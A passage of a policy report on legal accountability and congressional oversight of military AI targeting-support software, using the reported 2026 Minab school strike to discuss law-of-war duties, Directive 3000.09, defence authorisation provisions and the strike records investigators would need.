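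The way the Army buys NGC2 makes independent oversight even harder. NGC2 combines programmes bought under several sets of rules, and some of its equipment comes through a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff at the test office told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid some combat testing, but did not accuse the Army of doing so with NGC2. Even if an independent tester examined each programme separately, someone would still have to test them together, because errors can pass between them.

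## Law, investigation and oversight by Congress

Testing never removes every error, so a wrong recommendation will sometimes reach an officer with the authority to strike. The law of war gives that officer the same duties whether the recommendation came from software, a junior analyst or a spy. Human Rights Watch sets out these duties in *Iran* (2026), its statement on the US cruise missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian buildings from fighters and military sites, and may aim only at the latter. They must not attack a military site if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They must also take all feasible precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

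In the earlier farm shed example, the first duty rules out an attack because the shed now belongs to a cooperative. If a real launcher stood beside it, the second duty would require the commander to weigh the lives of the people inside. The third duty would require someone to look for fresh evidence of how people use the shed. Decision-support software affects this third duty most.

What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A headquarters under missile attack may have three minutes and one drone, while a staff that lists fixed sites months before a war can order new images of each. In Minab, officers reportedly relied on outdated data that still listed the school as part of a naval base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from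 the base appears some time between 2013 and 2016. The wall doesn't prove that the building was a school, but it was good reason to check the site again, and the military had about ten years to do so.

### What a commander must be able to show

Commanders can make mistakes without breaking the law. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had feared a Soviet advance that never came, and the tribunal judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time. But commanders can't use ignorance as a defense if they could easily have learned the facts. Human Rights Watch wants investigators to ask what those responsible for Minab should have known about the school, as well as what they did know.

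A commander who says "the platform ranked it first" has described the software's output but not explained why the target was lawful. A better explanation would include the evidence that the site was military, the date of that evidence, who checked it against something other than the platform's own record, and how the staff estimated the harm to civilians.

The commander needs to know how well the model works on this kind of target, but doesn't need to understand the mathematics inside it. If tests had shown that a detector works well in desert but badly in jungle, trusting its label there would be hard to defend.

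### Why responsibility is hard to place

Many people contribute to a strike. The New York Times reported, according to Human Rights Watch, that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the old data on Minab and Central Command officers used it to create the coordinates. Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System (MSS) then recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

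Each contributor in such a chain has a partly reasonable excuse. The agency never ordered a strike. The officers assumed that the agency kept its records up to date, and whoever approved the target assumed that the officers had verified it. The supplier can say that its software displayed the data its customer had entered. Nobody checked the building, even though all of them might have followed their procedures.

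The law treats governments and individuals differently. A government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, even if no one can identify a guilty officer. An individual commits a war crime only with criminal intent, which Human Rights Watch takes to include recklessness. An inquiry could therefore find that the United States violated the laws of war in Minab but that no American committed a war crime.

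Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so test results can change who is responsible. An officer who approves a bad target after 399 good ones may only have been careless. A general who has read that reviewers miss a third of planted errors at the current pace, and orders them to maintain it, is more likely to have been reckless. Senior people therefore have a motive to avoid commissioning such tests, which is a good reason for Congress to require them.

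Suing the supplier would be difficult. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this applies to a commercial platform that changes every few days. The rule gives a company a reason to report faults it has found, but not to look for more.

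### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It defines these weapons by their ability to "select and engage targets" without further human action, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023.

The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a congressional researcher who explains that this does not mean manual control. A person could study an area, decide to send a weapon there and leave it to find its own targets.

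Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

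A platform that only advises probably falls outside the process. MSS proposes a target, but a person approves it and directs the weapon, so the software does not itself select and engage anything. The directive's rule on human judgment also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has chosen, but it is still a rule about weapons. The Pentagon would apply the directive to a missile's guidance system, but not necessarily to the software that proposed its target.

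It is not always clear whether a person or the software has selected a target. Suppose a commander approves 50 launchers in the evening and the software sends drones against them through the night. A person has still selected every target if the software is only allowed to choose the order of attack. But if it is also allowed to replace a launcher that has left with a similar one it has just detected, the software is selecting targets, even if the contract describes its role differently.

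#### Whether the Pentagon revised it in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest one available to the public. A fiscal 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees, but not the public, within 30 days of any change, so Congress may know of revisions that have not been published.

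Even the directive's existing text is hard to judge in practice because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. Better definitions of autonomy would help with the drones in the example above, but they would not by themselves extend the directive to a platform that leaves every choice to a person.

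### Legal review of new weapons

Pentagon policy separately requires military lawyers to review a new weapon before the services acquire or use it. They ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target. These questions suit a bomb or a mine, but software that recommends targets does not itself injure anyone, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is not a weapon.

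A 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined requires its members to review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, and some lawyers think software that changes how an army selects its targets is such a method. Gen. Chris Donahue, whose corps developed MSS for targeting, accepted that it was a weapons system, though his description doesn't settle the legal question. The case for review is strongest where the software is connected to the weapon, as in the set-up Palantir described, which sends an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer.

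The Army would need to repeat at least part of a legal review after major updates to an AI system, because a single review would go out of date as quickly as a single approval test.

### What the 2026 strategy changed

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, which included the "any lawful use" order, prioritized speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Pentagon strategy cannot override the law of war or an act of Congress, but the secretary controls the department's own directives. An official deciding whether a review can wait now has written guidance that delay is the greater risk.

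NSPM-11 reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, DefenseScoop reports. The Brennan Center notes that agencies could waive the safeguards in that administration's 2024 memorandum if they were "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The new memorandum still calls for tests of a system's security and reliability, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

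### The civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan, with specialist staff, to reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch credits US forces with improvements in recent years, such as using several sources of intelligence and having teams advise on the civilians who live and work near a target. By March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon had shut down most of its civilian-protection work.

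Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Their work includes identifying schools near military bases, so they might well have found this one. But a small team could not have closely examined every site on a list of more than 1,000, and it might have started from the same outdated records.

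The Pentagon does not appear to have published a specific reason for these cuts, though it did give one for the cuts to its independent test office. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials thought other staff could do the work or thought the work slowed down strikes.

### The inquiries into Minab

By 11 March, the press had reported the military's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and had made a targeting mistake. The Pentagon began an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

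In March, 46 senators and more than 120 representatives wrote to the Pentagon asking for answers. It does not appear to have published a full reply. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that it release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow wrote again on 13 October, asking Hegseth to give a publication date by the 26th. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date.

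Human Rights Watch asked Congress for a hearing specifically on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role. Congress does not appear to have held one. Letters are easy to ignore, but a committee with majority support can issue subpoenas or withhold money without a new law.

A United Nations fact-finding mission, the first to publish its conclusions, found that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian authorities had earlier reported at least 175 deaths. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian building. Reasonable grounds are enough to call for a prosecution, but a court would need much stronger proof to convict. The United States does not appear to have given the mission a detailed public answer.

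The UN's conclusion and the military's preliminary one agree about who fired and differ mainly on the officers' state of mind. The officers made a mistake if they honestly and reasonably believed the building belonged to the navy, but a prosecutor could argue that they were reckless if they knew the record might be years out of date and did not check. Retired Gen. David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does not establish what that person knew or how closely he or she looked.

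### What Congress has already required

Congress has done most of its work on military AI through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. The president signed the fiscal 2026 act into law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act.

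One provision requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This builds on a 2025 requirement for annual reports on autonomous weapons until 2029. Basumallik and colleagues propose that the Pentagon also report extensions, since a waiver could otherwise run for years without further notice. Congress will learn little about MSS from these reports if the directive doesn't cover it.

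Another provision requires a team from across the department to develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, covering performance, testing, security and ethics, and to assess every major AI system by January 2028. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, which MSS passed long ago. The January 2028 deadline is nearly two years after the start of the Iran campaign. If MSS is updated as often as the 18th Airborne Corps updated its software during its deployment, it will go through about 150 updates between the signing of the act and that deadline.

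The 500-user threshold could also exclude systems that should be covered. A detection model that 40 people use to choose targets for raids can do far more harm than a chatbot that a million people use to edit memos. A threshold based on what a system helps to decide would suit targeting better.

The act also set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI and to report by 31 January 2027. It gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and as of 30 June 2026 Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. A separate provision requires security standards for AI suppliers, covering threats such as corrupted training data.

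### The bills for 2027

The act for fiscal 2027 is further along but is not yet law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill. The rules described here come from the earlier versions, so anyone relying on them should check the act as signed by the president.

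The House subcommittee on cyber and technology wrote the provision that matters most for decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies within a year for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. It lists software for planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks, functions that closely match those of MSS.

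The Senate committee wrote more detailed rules, mostly following a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee also included parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly intended to keep people in authority over lethal force. The Republican majority accepted the text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while regulating them.

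| Subject | House subcommittee text, May 2026 | Senate committee text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Autonomous weapons, and AI that recommends or influences the use of force | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human role | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules for stepping in and overriding | Operators must be able to supervise, stop and take manual control |
| Records | The Pentagon sets "appropriate" rules for auditing and tracing decisions | Systems keep the data and logic behind target selection |
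| Failures | A programme to report and fix AI incidents | A store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Ban | None in the provision | No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

Combining the two provisions would be stronger than either alone, because the House's is clearer about which software it covers and the Senate's about what a system must do. Basumallik and colleagues report that the committee version of the House bill would also make the Pentagon set procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and can end a use of force. That would help with the chain of excuses described above, provided the named person had the time and information to do the job.

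### Whether decision support needs its own rules

Some people think the existing law is enough. The duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, to weigh civilian harm and to take precautions don't mention technology, so they can't become obsolete. Human Rights Watch could condemn the Minab strike without citing any rule about AI. New rules also take time to write and follow, and a definition that fits the software of 2026 may not cover the software of 2028.

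This is right about the standard but doesn't solve the problem of evidence. Nobody can judge whether an officer took feasible precautions without a record of what the screen showed and what the officer did next. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, for example, Central Command could not establish whether AI had helped to select the target.

Others want separate rules for decision support. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress in October to put strong safeguards into the 2027 act. The Brennan Center wants mandatory testing, before and during use, of any AI that puts lives or rights at risk. The usual reason is that human approval may become "a mere formality", as Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House puts it in an article by Klare.

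The limits of decision support are hard to define, because even a fuel table or a chatbot's summary of a weather report can influence a decision about force. If every such tool needed the same approval as MSS, staffs would wait months for trivial software or quietly ignore the rule. Under the House text, the Pentagon sorts systems according to their consequences, but it could put an awkward system in a lenient category.

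A third group would bar some uses entirely. The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons has support in both parties, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would extend it to nuclear targeting. A ban works well for launches because they are rare, easy to define and impossible to undo. Conventional targeting is harder to restrict this way. Human Rights Watch says the military should not base targeting decisions *solely* on AI recommendations, but an officer who glances at the screen for 20 seconds could claim to have used human judgement.

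The case for separate rules is strongest for record-keeping, because keeping a log takes a commander almost no time, and weakest for detailed performance thresholds written into law, because the models will change before Congress amends the law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them.

### The records an investigator would need

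A useful record would let an outsider reconstruct a strike without relying on anyone's memory.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Data versions: each source record as it stood that day, with the date a person last checked it | Whether the information was already wrong, and who could have corrected it |
| Model version, with its thresholds and ranking weights | Whether the same fault affected other strikes |
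| Recommendation, with the full list of options on the screen | Whether the software or a person first proposed the target |
| User's changes | Whether anyone corrected an error, removed a warning or overrode a doubt |
| Time spent, and which source files the reviewer opened | Whether the review could have caught the error |
| Approval: the person's name, authority and reasons, with any legal advice | Who must answer for the decision |

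The first two records would let investigators run the recommendation again. In a case like Minab, they could correct the building's entry and see whether the platform still proposed the school as a target. If it didn't, the old data would be a necessary part of the explanation; otherwise, they would have to look for another fault. A language model may give a different answer each time, so they would have to run its step many times and count how often each answer appeared.

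Limited storage is a poor reason not to keep these records. At 50 megabytes per target, the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would fill 650 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Full drone video would take far more space, but the platform could save the frames the reviewer saw and a reference to the original video.

Neither the unit that carried out the strike nor the supplier should hold the only copy of the records, since both may come under investigation. An inspector general's office could keep a second copy that nobody can edit, and cleared congressional staff could examine a sample each year.

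An analyst who almost approved a strike on a farm truck has valuable information, but is unlikely to report it if doing so might lead to a court-martial. The incident database in the Senate text would probably collect more of these near misses if the military promised not to punish people who report them honestly, while keeping the strike log available to prosecutors.

Inspectors should also test the log in advance by choosing 30 strikes at random and trying to reconstruct each one. Even if all 30 records are complete, up to about 10% of the others could still have gaps, at 95% confidence. If any record is incomplete, the military could find out why before investigators need the log to examine a strike on a school.
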